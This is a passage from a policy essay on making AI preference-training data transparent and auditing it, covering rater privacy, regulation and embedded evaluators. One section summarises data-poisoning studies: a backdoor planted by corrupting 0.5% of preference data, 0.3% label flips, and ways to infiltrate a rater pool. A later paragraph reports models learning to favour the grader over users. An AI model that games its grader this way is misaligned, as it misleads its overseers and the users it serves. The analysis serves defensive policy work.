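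Finally, a developer can ask raters for consent. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) published the age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity of every person who judged the similarity of faces for its dataset, all of whom had agreed to this. It also replaced each person's identifier on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with a random one. The new identifier stops readers from looking a rater up on the site, but they could still recognize her if few others in the dataset share her combination of traits.

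Asking raters for consent is a good solution only if they can refuse. A rater who must tick a box to get the job has little choice. If raters can refuse without penalty, the published data will leave out those who do, so it may not represent the whole pool even if it is accurate for those who agreed. For example, a gay rater in a country that punishes homosexuality has an obvious reason to refuse.

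### What raters could gain and lose

The face study shows that some raters will let researchers publish quite personal facts about them when asked. It is weak evidence of what chatbot raters want from a disclosure law, because the task was different and the participants agreed to only one research project. Chatbot raters' interests are easier to see when facts about individuals are separated from facts about the job.

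Raters have good reasons to want the second kind published. Casper and colleagues cite 2023 reporting that OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for mentally and emotionally demanding work. Raters for the Community Alignment dataset earned at least $28 an hour, more than 14 times as much. The jobs and countries were different, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was cheated. But a worker who knew both figures would be in a better position to ask for more.

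Disclosure could also harm raters. A vendor might learn from published pay rates that it could hire cheaper workers elsewhere. If a model became notorious for its politics, publishing the instructions might direct anger at the raters who followed them. The first risk seems modest because vendors already know the market far better than raters do. Keeping raters' names private would address the second, since angry readers can't harass people they can't identify, so that risk gives little reason to withhold the instructions.

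A promise not to reveal a rater's name protects the rater, but a clause that forbids her to discuss her pay or instructions mainly protects the developer and the vendor. Although she may benefit indirectly if confidentiality helps her employer win contracts, the clause stops her from comparing pay with other raters, describing her experience to her next employer, or telling a regulator that the instructions her employer published differ from the ones she received.

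That last restriction would harm the rater and also weaken a disclosure law, because regulators would depend on workers' complaints to catch false claims. Casper and colleagues include whistleblowers among the people policies should protect. A law could cancel confidentiality clauses where they cover pay, working conditions and false statements to the public, but leave them in force for material such as an expert guide to judging tax advice.

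Commercial secrecy also does little to protect raters' privacy if their employer stores too much information about them, as the reported theft of identity documents from Mercor suggests. Vendors have some reason to collect such documents, since they need to check that applicants who claim to be doctors are, but collecting more information to prevent fraud also exposes more of it to theft.

Raters may also suffer as members of a group, as the guesswork about Nigerians and "delve" suggests. Better information about the raters' instructions might have helped in that case, but a minimum cell size would not have, because nobody had identified an individual. If a developer publishes the countries where its raters live but not the instructions it gave them, readers are likely to attribute the model's habits to the raters' nationality even when the instructions caused them.

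### How few bad judgements it takes

The security objection is that disclosure would make it easier to corrupt preference data. Someone who wanted a chatbot to praise a product or a government could pay raters to favour answers that do so, take the job themselves, or send people who pretend to have the expertise a vendor is looking for. The objection deserves attention because, in experiments, a small share of corrupted judgements has been enough to change a model.

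*SAFER* (2025), a paper on detecting and altering safety-related features inside reward models, summarises two 2024 experiments in which researchers tampered with preference data. In one, they planted a backdoor, or hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, by corrupting as little as 0.5% of the data. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. In the other, researchers manipulated models by reversing only 0.3% of the preference labels, and they got around conventional defences.

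Corrupting a larger share of the preference data does more damage, though not in proportion. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark. Tests of many models on it showed a "log-linear" relationship between the share of corrupted data and the effect. On the usual reading of that term, each tenfold increase in the share adds about the same amount of damage, so going from 0.1% to 1% matters about as much as going from 1% to 10%. The first few corrupted judgements would then do the most harm per judgement. The paper also warns that standard tests can miss the hidden behaviours that result.

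The number of dishonest raters needed depends on the size of the pool. If 40 raters share the work equally, each supplies 2.5% of the judgements, which is five times the 0.5% used in the backdoor experiment. The 3,603 raters behind the Community Alignment dataset supplied an average of about 0.03% each, so it would take 18 average raters to reach 0.5%. A small pool therefore gives each rater more influence over the model, as well as making raters easier to identify. A developer can limit that influence by capping how many judgements it accepts from any one person, whether or not outsiders know who the raters are.

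The experiments probably overstate what a bribed rater could do. Researchers who alter a dataset can choose which records to corrupt, while a rater usually judges whatever the vendor sends her. Some projects give raters more freedom. Casper and colleagues point out that raters for Anthropic's early assistant could hold open-ended conversations with the model, so a malicious rater could have chosen the subject. A frontier developer may also filter out suspicious judgements, and it combines the rest with AI feedback and other training. A 0.5% result in a research set-up therefore doesn't show that 0.5% would be enough to corrupt GPT-6 Astra.

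More importantly for a disclosure duty, the attacker in these scenarios doesn't need published instructions, because every rater, whether honest, bribed or a spy, already has them. An outsider who wants to corrupt the data lacks a way to reach the raters or become one. A list of raters' names would give him a way, and a notice of where the vendor is currently hiring would too, to a lesser degree.

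Ordinary users are easier to imitate than paid raters, because anyone can open an account and press a thumbs-up button. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who cut costs by taking data from a product's users may get biased or even poisoned data. Announcing that these clicks train the next model might encourage organised campaigns to manipulate it. However, OpenAI already disclosed that it trained on such clicks when it explained GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. Any developer that relies on clicks has to defend against such campaigns anyway, and it could disclose the practice without revealing how it recognises suspicious accounts.

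### Cheating that secrecy has not stopped

Most bad judgements probably come from people who are rushing to finish rather than trying to influence the model. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that knowledge workers were increasingly handing their tasks to chatbots. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so raters are presumably more tempted to cheat this way and harder to catch.

Studies outside the companies give some idea of how much careless work a researcher may have to remove. Juzek and Ward, for example, excluded nearly half of their online participants. A vendor that trains its raters and employs them for months should do better than a one-off online study, but its customers usually can't see how many raters it would have had to exclude.

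Raters' undeclared use of AI can change what a model learns even if nobody means any harm. Suppose 80% of the people in a pool prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, but the chatbot some of them secretly use picks the blunt answer only 40% of the time. If a quarter of the judgements come from the chatbot, 70% of the records will favour bluntness (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4). The reward model will then score the blunt answer about 0.85 points higher than the tactful one, instead of the 1.39 points it would have learned from the raters' own judgements. The developer would also sincerely report that people had made every judgement.

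Raters cheat even though developers publish very little about them, so secrecy is not a sufficient defence. It might still be useful if more disclosure would make cheating worse, which depends on what the developer reveals. Many vendors probably mix in hidden test questions with known answers, and a rater who knew which ones they were could answer those carefully and guess the rest. A statement that the developer had removed 12% of its raters for suspected use of AI would not help her do this, and others would learn from it that the developer had looked for the problem.

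### What happened when Google published its guidelines

The closest precedent for publishing rating instructions comes from web search. Google pays outside vendors to employ people who judge its search results by a common set of guidelines. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a public overview of the programme, reports about 16,000 raters who together speak more than 80 languages: roughly 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Each region has at least 1,000 raters, so these figures expose nobody, but they also don't show whether the Asian raters are mostly in India or Japan.

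Google at first published only part of its search quality rating guidelines. It released a 43-page version in 2013, after the guidelines had leaked several times, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Publishes Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For First Time*. The same site's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release* soon reported that this was an edited version of a longer document already circulating among website owners. A full 125-page version had leaked in 2011. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015) reported that Google released the complete guidelines, by then 160 pages long, in November 2015.

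Google (2015) said it had published the guidelines to be transparent about how it works and to help website owners understand what it looks for. The leaks must have made the decision easier, because professionals who made a living from search rankings could already get the document, so keeping it from everyone else protected little. Google said then that it would publish big changes periodically but not every change. It now keeps a public log of its revisions at the end of the guidelines.

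People did try to exploit what Google had disclosed. Under the guidelines, raters consider a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness (E-E-A-T). Marketers began to sell "EEAT optimization" services, and Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, describes some who invented authors, biographies and experience. In January 2025 Google added instructions about such tricks, which Search Engine Journal lists as made-up author profiles, false professional credentials and fake physical shops. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) tell raters to give pages that use them the lowest rating.

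It is hard to say how much of this gaming the guidelines caused. Google also discusses E-E-A-T in its advice to website owners, so marketers could have learned about it there. A website might also have invented a doctor anyway, since visitors trust doctors too. Google evidently found the gaming tolerable, because it responded by adding to the guidelines and kept publishing them.

At least one search-optimisation specialist has become a Google rater, and he describes his surprise at being hired in Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*. He puts the number of raters at 12,000. If they all did the same amount of work, he would have supplied about 0.008% of the ratings. The public guidelines may have helped him prepare, because Google makes raters pass a test on them. But the weakness was in the hiring process, and screening applicants for conflicts of interest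 would have addressed it better than keeping the guidelines secret.

### How search rating differs from training a chatbot

Rating search results can be very similar to rating AI responses. In Google's side-by-side experiments, raters see two sets of results, one with a proposed change and one without, and say which they prefer and why. Google ran 124,942 of these experiments in 2023, according to *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. In its guidelines, Google tells raters to represent the cultural standards of the place where they live and to set aside their own opinions, religion and politics. The Community Alignment researchers told their raters nearly the opposite, and readers can see the difference because both sets of instructions are public.

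Google says that the ratings "do not directly impact ranking" and that no single one can move a page up or down. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google trains a family of ranking models, called RankEmbed, partly on scores from human raters. Both can be true because, although no rating of a particular page decides its position, many ratings together help train a model that ranks pages no rater has seen. Search is therefore a reasonable comparison for chatbots, whose reward models learn from preference judgements in much the same way.

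However, outsiders have far more to gain from reading Google's guidelines than from reading an AI developer's. Millions of website owners compete for a place in the search results, and each can rewrite their pages to look better to a rater. In preference training, the developer's own models usually write the answers that raters compare, so outsiders have little to rewrite. The gaming that followed Google's publication therefore has no close equivalent among paid chatbot raters, which makes the precedent more encouraging than it first appears.

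A chatbot developer could also be more vulnerable than Google in one respect. Google's ranking models learn from search logs as well as from raters, and its systems weigh many other signals, including links between pages. By contrast, the way a chatbot discusses a sensitive subject might depend on a few thousand judgements from a small group of raters. That makes it more important to keep outsiders from reaching the raters, but it doesn't make the text of their instructions more useful to an attacker.

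For a decade, Google has published its main rater guidelines and rough numbers of raters while keeping names, individual ratings and project details private. The guidelines refer to separate instructions for particular projects, which are not public. When the US government asked the court to make Google share the data behind RankEmbed with competitors, the government conceded that the raters' scores would not be included.

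### Which facts carry the risk

The table applies the same division to preference data. The risk ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and the rating for cross-tabulation assumes a small pool of raters.

| Fact | Risk to raters' privacy | Help to someone who wants to corrupt the data | Safer form of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' names or contact details | High | High, since he would know whom to approach | None |
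| Where and when a vendor is hiring | Low | High, since he could apply | The selection criteria, after collection ends |
| Hidden test questions | None | High, since a careless or dishonest rater could pass them | The kinds of check, and how many raters failed |
| Judgements linked by a rater's code | High on contested subjects | Low | Combined results for large groups |
| Traits cross-tabulated in a small pool | High | Moderate, if he can identify people from them | Separate totals, with small groups merged |
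| Totals by country for a large pool | Low | Low | Publishable as they are |
| Rating instructions | None | Low, since every rater has them | Publishable, except for details that would reveal how to get dangerous answers |
| Pay ranges and working conditions | Low | Low | Ranges by country or type of work |

Recruitment details are the hardest to classify as safe or unsafe to disclose. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* recommends that dataset developers document how they found and selected their raters, and readers need this information to judge whether the pool was skewed. Disclosing it only after collection ends removes much of the risk of manipulation, because nobody can join a finished project, but some risk remains if the vendor uses the same website to recruit for its next one. In that case, the developer could say that it used a general crowdwork site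 or a professional network without naming it.

Specialist raters need more protection than the table suggests, because there may be very few of them even in a pool of thousands. If a developer disclosed that its medical raters included five cardiologists in Belgium, many of their colleagues could work out who they were. The developer could leave out the country and still disclose the number and profession, which matter more for judging whether competent people assessed the model's advice about heart disease.

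## Confidential disclosure to auditors and regulators

Some advocates would require developers to disclose their preference data practices but share the sensitive parts only with people bound to secrecy. A developer could then tell an auditor, for example, that five of its raters are cardiologists in Belgium without revealing this to the raters' colleagues. Casper and colleagues accept that publishing details behind a model's capabilities might help people misuse the technology. But they argue that a developer can often describe its safety measures without revealing anything others could implement, and that when it can't, it can disclose the details privately to auditors.

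Casper and colleagues were thinking of misuse, but private disclosure would also answer most of the other objections to openness. A rival can't copy a guide to judging tax advice if only an auditor has read it. Reporting to a regulator is easier to reconcile with a vendor's confidentiality clause than publishing is. And a company would struggle to claim that a government had destroyed its trade secret if officials kept the information confidential.

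Confidential disclosure works only if the recipients can protect what they receive. An auditor who held copies of several developers' preference judgements would attract criminals like those who broke into Mercor. A careful law would have auditors examine the most sensitive records on the developer's own computers and take away only their findings.

### What regulators can already demand

The EU comes closest to having such a system. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include where the training data came from, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them, and how it looked for biases. For models that pose systemic risks, a category meant to cover frontier models, the provider must also describe adaptations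 such as alignment and fine-tuning.

Preference judgements are training data, and developers use them for alignment, so the documentation should cover them. But Annex XI doesn't specifically mention rating instructions or the makeup of the rater pool. A provider might write that trained annotators compared answers under detailed guidelines and consider that sufficient. The AI Office could then ask for the guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that don't comply. The public would not normally learn about the request or what the provider disclosed.

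The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, provides a second channel. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that signatories should generally have independent outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The evaluators should get adequate documentation, which "may include" training data, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, but Meta has declined.

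Those evaluations cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An evaluator would have good reason to request data on users' thumbs-up clicks if they suspected that the model had learned from it to manipulate people, but probably not if they wanted to know why the model leans left on housing policy.

California's SB 53 covers preference data only where relevant to catastrophic risk. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing such risks, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

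SB 53 is more useful here as a model for redaction. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But the law doesn't require an independent auditor to read that text and confirm that the redactions were justified. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is otherwise quite similar, according to Kodama and Chen.

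### Bills that would add auditors

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits every year from 2028, with a redacted public report. An auditor would see what the public report leaves out and could object to a redaction made only to avoid embarrassment. But SB 315 is a frontier-safety measure like California's SB 53, so its auditors would probably examine preference data only if they suspected a serious safety problem. A legislature that wanted audits of preference data could use the same arrangement with different questions for the auditors.

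In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would make large frontier developers hire licensed auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the auditors would have full access to records, personnel and systems. This access would be broad enough to include rating instructions and raters' individual judgements. But the auditors would check compliance with safety plans for catastrophes, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

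The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan is now reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that the new version would add audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors, but they do not mention raters.

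H.R. 8094, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, is the federal bill closest to the subject. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write disclosure rules for large models, including any with more than 10 million monthly users. Companies would publish some information and submit the rest to the FTC, which could keep sensitive or personal information private. They would have to summarise how they collect training data and broadly describe its composition, including "types of demographic information".

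H.R. 8094 does not mention raters, rating instructions or data vendors, but the FTC could reasonably decide that "how training data is collected" covers all three. The FTC would also have to review its rules every year. The bill also calls for a description of the company's efforts to align its model with a federal risk framework, a similar technical standard or the company's own behaviour specification. A company that chose its own specification could hardly avoid describing preference training, but one that chose the federal framework could leave its raters out.

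The bill protects commercial secrets less clearly than its sponsor suggests. Representative Don Beyer told Bloomberg Government that he didn't want companies "giving away their secret sauce" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). Yet the bill permits redactions only for security, public safety and compliance with federal law, not for trade secrets. A developer's tax guide would stay private only if the FTC classed it as sensitive. Companies may also redact what they send the FTC, so they could withhold their instructions on dangerous topics from the regulator as well as the public.

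None of this is imminent. At the end of August, LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) showed no action since the bill went to committee in March. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, but Beyer could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. A Senate bill from September, the AI Systems Transparency Act, would also rely on the FTC. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* describes duties to disclose what data models collect and what safeguards they have, which are even further from preference data.

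### Evaluators inside the companies

While Congress debated, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began to give outsiders access. Both companies' chief executives had promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's reasoning is close to Casper and colleagues'. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It gives that information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

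UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may request the removal of a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. Rating instructions don't obviously fall into any of the reported categories, so METR could perhaps quote them if they were relevant to a risk. Other evaluators have weaker terms, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

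OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they can see training and evaluation data, source code and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to researchers. METR's assignment is to look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire's is to analyse models during training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. In a six-week pilot, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of whether its trained models deceive and manipulate people.

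The fourth, Apollo Research, will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI that bears directly on preference data. In that work, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users asked for or what OpenAI's leadership said it wanted. If training works this way, an evaluator needs to know who or what the grader was and what it was told to prefer.

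No published assignment covers that question for human raters. The evaluators could probably get access to much of the preference data if their work required it, but neither company has asked them to find out whose values its models learned. But the new programmes show that a frontier developer can give outsiders access to training data without publishing it, which will make it harder for developers to argue that confidential disclosure is unworkable.

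### A sample scheme

A disclosure duty for preference data could divide the information among four recipients. The table shows one way to do this, assuming a regulator that can demand documents, an auditor who inspects each developer yearly, and researchers whom the regulator has vetted.

| Item | Public | Regulator | Auditor | Vetted researchers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on politics, morality, tone and refusals | Every version, without lines that would help someone get dangerous answers | Full text | Full text | Full text, except the dangerous lines | Readers need these most, and rivals would gain least from them |
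| Instructions on code, medicine, tax and other expert work | A list of subjects | On request | Full text | Full text after a year | A rival could hand them straight to its own raters |
| Makeup of the rater pool | Separate totals, with small groups merged | The same | Full table without names | Full table, on the developer's computers | Detailed combinations of traits can identify people |
| Selection and quality checks | Criteria, and the share of raters and judgements removed | Full rules | Full rules and hidden test questions | Full rules without the test questions | Dishonest raters could exploit the test questions |
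| Vendors' names | None | All | All, with contracts | None | A would-be infiltrator could use them, but the regulator may need to question the vendor |
| Share of AI feedback | A figure for each broad topic, with the principles applied | The same | Training records | The same as the public | The figures expose nobody and are needed to interpret everything else |
| Individual judgements | None | Only in an investigation | All, on the developer's computers | A random sample, on the developer's computers | They are expensive to collect and can identify raters |

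The distinction between expertise and values is still the hardest to draw. A developer might classify the instruction in the earlier example, about referring users to a doctor, as medical expertise. Under this scheme, the auditor would read the instruction anyway and could rule that the public is entitled to see it. This is an advantage over a law that lets the developer alone classify its instructions.

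The auditor could also measure the sentence's effect. In that example, it raised the share of judgements favouring caution from 30% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need only about 40 independent judgements with the sentence and 40 without it. If the sentence had raised the share only from 55% to 60%, the auditor would need about 1,500 of each. Real raters each judge many answers, so their judgements are not fully independent and the auditor would need more of them, but the larger test would still cost far less than a new preference dataset.

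Checking whether a developer had published every version of its instructions would also be manageable. Suppose 1% of the judgements came from raters following a version the developer had not published. If the auditor picked 300 judgements at random and traced each to its instructions, the chance of finding at least one from the unpublished version would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The developer could defeat this test by leaving those judgements out of the files it showed the auditor, so the auditor would compare the files with the vendor's invoices and with records of the data used in training.

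### What the scheme would achieve

The scheme would serve auditing better than advocates' other two aims for disclosure. If a company claimed that its model reflected the public's values, the auditor could check that claim against the full rater pool, the rules for discarding judgements, and the judgements before and after discarding. If discarding had turned an even split into a 60% majority, as in the earlier example, the public report could give both percentages without identifying any rater.

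The scheme would only partly serve attribution. Everyone could read the instructions on contested subjects, and the auditor could test how much they had influenced raters' choices. But confirming that those choices had in turn changed the model would require retraining, which the scheme gives nobody the power to order. A law could let the auditor request a small retraining experiment when a finding was important enough, though the developer would object to the cost.

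Confidential disclosure mostly fails to make reproduction possible. Other scientists can't repeat an analysis of data they can't see, and they have only the auditor's word that the analysis was competent. Navaie criticized AI safety research because independent teams don't test its main claims, and an auditor's confidential report would be another untested claim.

Confidential disclosure would limit outside research less if vetted researchers could also analyse the preference judgements. Statistical agencies have long let approved researchers analyse confidential census records in secure facilities and take out only results that identify nobody. A second team can apply for the same access and check the first team's work. A similar arrangement for preference judgements would let researchers repeat the calculations, but they still couldn't collect new judgements under the same conditions while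 the expert instructions remained secret. Publishing the instructions that cover contested questions would at least allow new experiments on the subjects where people most distrust the models.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient with it. There is good evidence of this from environmental auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported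 more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that payment alone caused the leniency. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a rater pool was suitable, so lenient auditing of preference data is probably harder to catch.

The AI industry has not settled how financially independent evaluators should be from the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic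 is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. But those inspectors answer to the regulator, and banks can't refuse them. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026) make the same criticism, that voluntary access reaches only as far as the companies allow, and they want audits to be mandatory and independent. For preference data, the Gujarat remedy would be easy to write into law. Developers would pay a levy, and the regulator would assign the auditors, rotate them and recheck a sample of their work.

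Auditors' independence also depends on what they may see and whom they may talk to. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

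Similar limits on an audit of preference data could hide the most important evidence. The official instructions might be harmless even though a project manager had told raters in a chat room to mark down answers that criticised a politician. An auditor could learn this only from the messages or from someone who had read them, so a statutory auditor would need access to the messages and the right to interview raters employed by a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues recommend both whistleblower protections and outside evaluation because each can bring out facts that a company's own disclosures omit. SB 53 and California's general labour law protect employees based in California, so they would do little for a rater in Nairobi.

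Employees also have to believe that talking to an evaluator is safe. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A law could prevent the confusion by stating that answering an authorised auditor's questions does not breach a confidentiality agreement.

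### Whether anyone has the staff

Even a fully independent auditor may have too few staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to miss problems in the areas it never reaches. He points out that whole teams of examiners review large banks, using procedures established over decades.

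This objection is weaker for preference data than for catastrophic risk, because the task is much smaller. Suppose a regulator covered eight developers that each released two major models a year, and three people needed six weeks to check the preference data behind each model. That would take 288 person-weeks a year (8 × 2 × 3 × 6), or about seven full-time auditors. The real figure could easily be several times higher if the data covered dozens of languages, but a regulator could still afford it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, for example, would have given the federal office overseeing frontier AI $300 million over three years.

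Finding qualified auditors would be harder than paying for them. Auditing rating instructions requires knowledge of both survey methods and machine learning, and AI companies can offer people with those skills far more than a government can.

A regulator may also have its own political interests. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told Bloomberg Government that companies might be wary of the agency's rulemaking while it faces accusations of politicisation. The concern is especially serious when officials read a chatbot's instructions on immigration or abortion in private, because they could pressure the developer to change them without the public seeing either version. The sample scheme therefore makes those instructions public.

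### Vetted researchers and delay

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent in Article 40, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to share data with vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure, and willing to publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the authorities to amend a request that would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The Act doesn't give researchers a general right to AI developers' training data, but most of its conditions could apply to preference judgements with little change.

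The EU precedent suggests that access could be slow. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but the detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025. Each application also needs approval, which a platform can delay by objecting. If a researcher waited a year for preference data, the company might already have replaced the model trained on it.

Late findings would still have some value. If researchers found in 2028 that rules for discarding preference data had shifted a 2026 model's politics, they could ask whether the developer still used those rules. A regulator could shorten the wait by vetting researchers in advance, so that only each project needed approval, and by setting a deadline for the developer's objections.

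Researchers can study an old model's preference data only if the developer has kept the data, every version of the instructions, and the judgements it excluded. A disclosure law could require developers to keep all of these for five years, the retention period in SB 53. The requirement would have to apply from the start of collection. Otherwise, a developer could delete the excluded judgements before the first audit, and auditors could not compare them with the ones it used.
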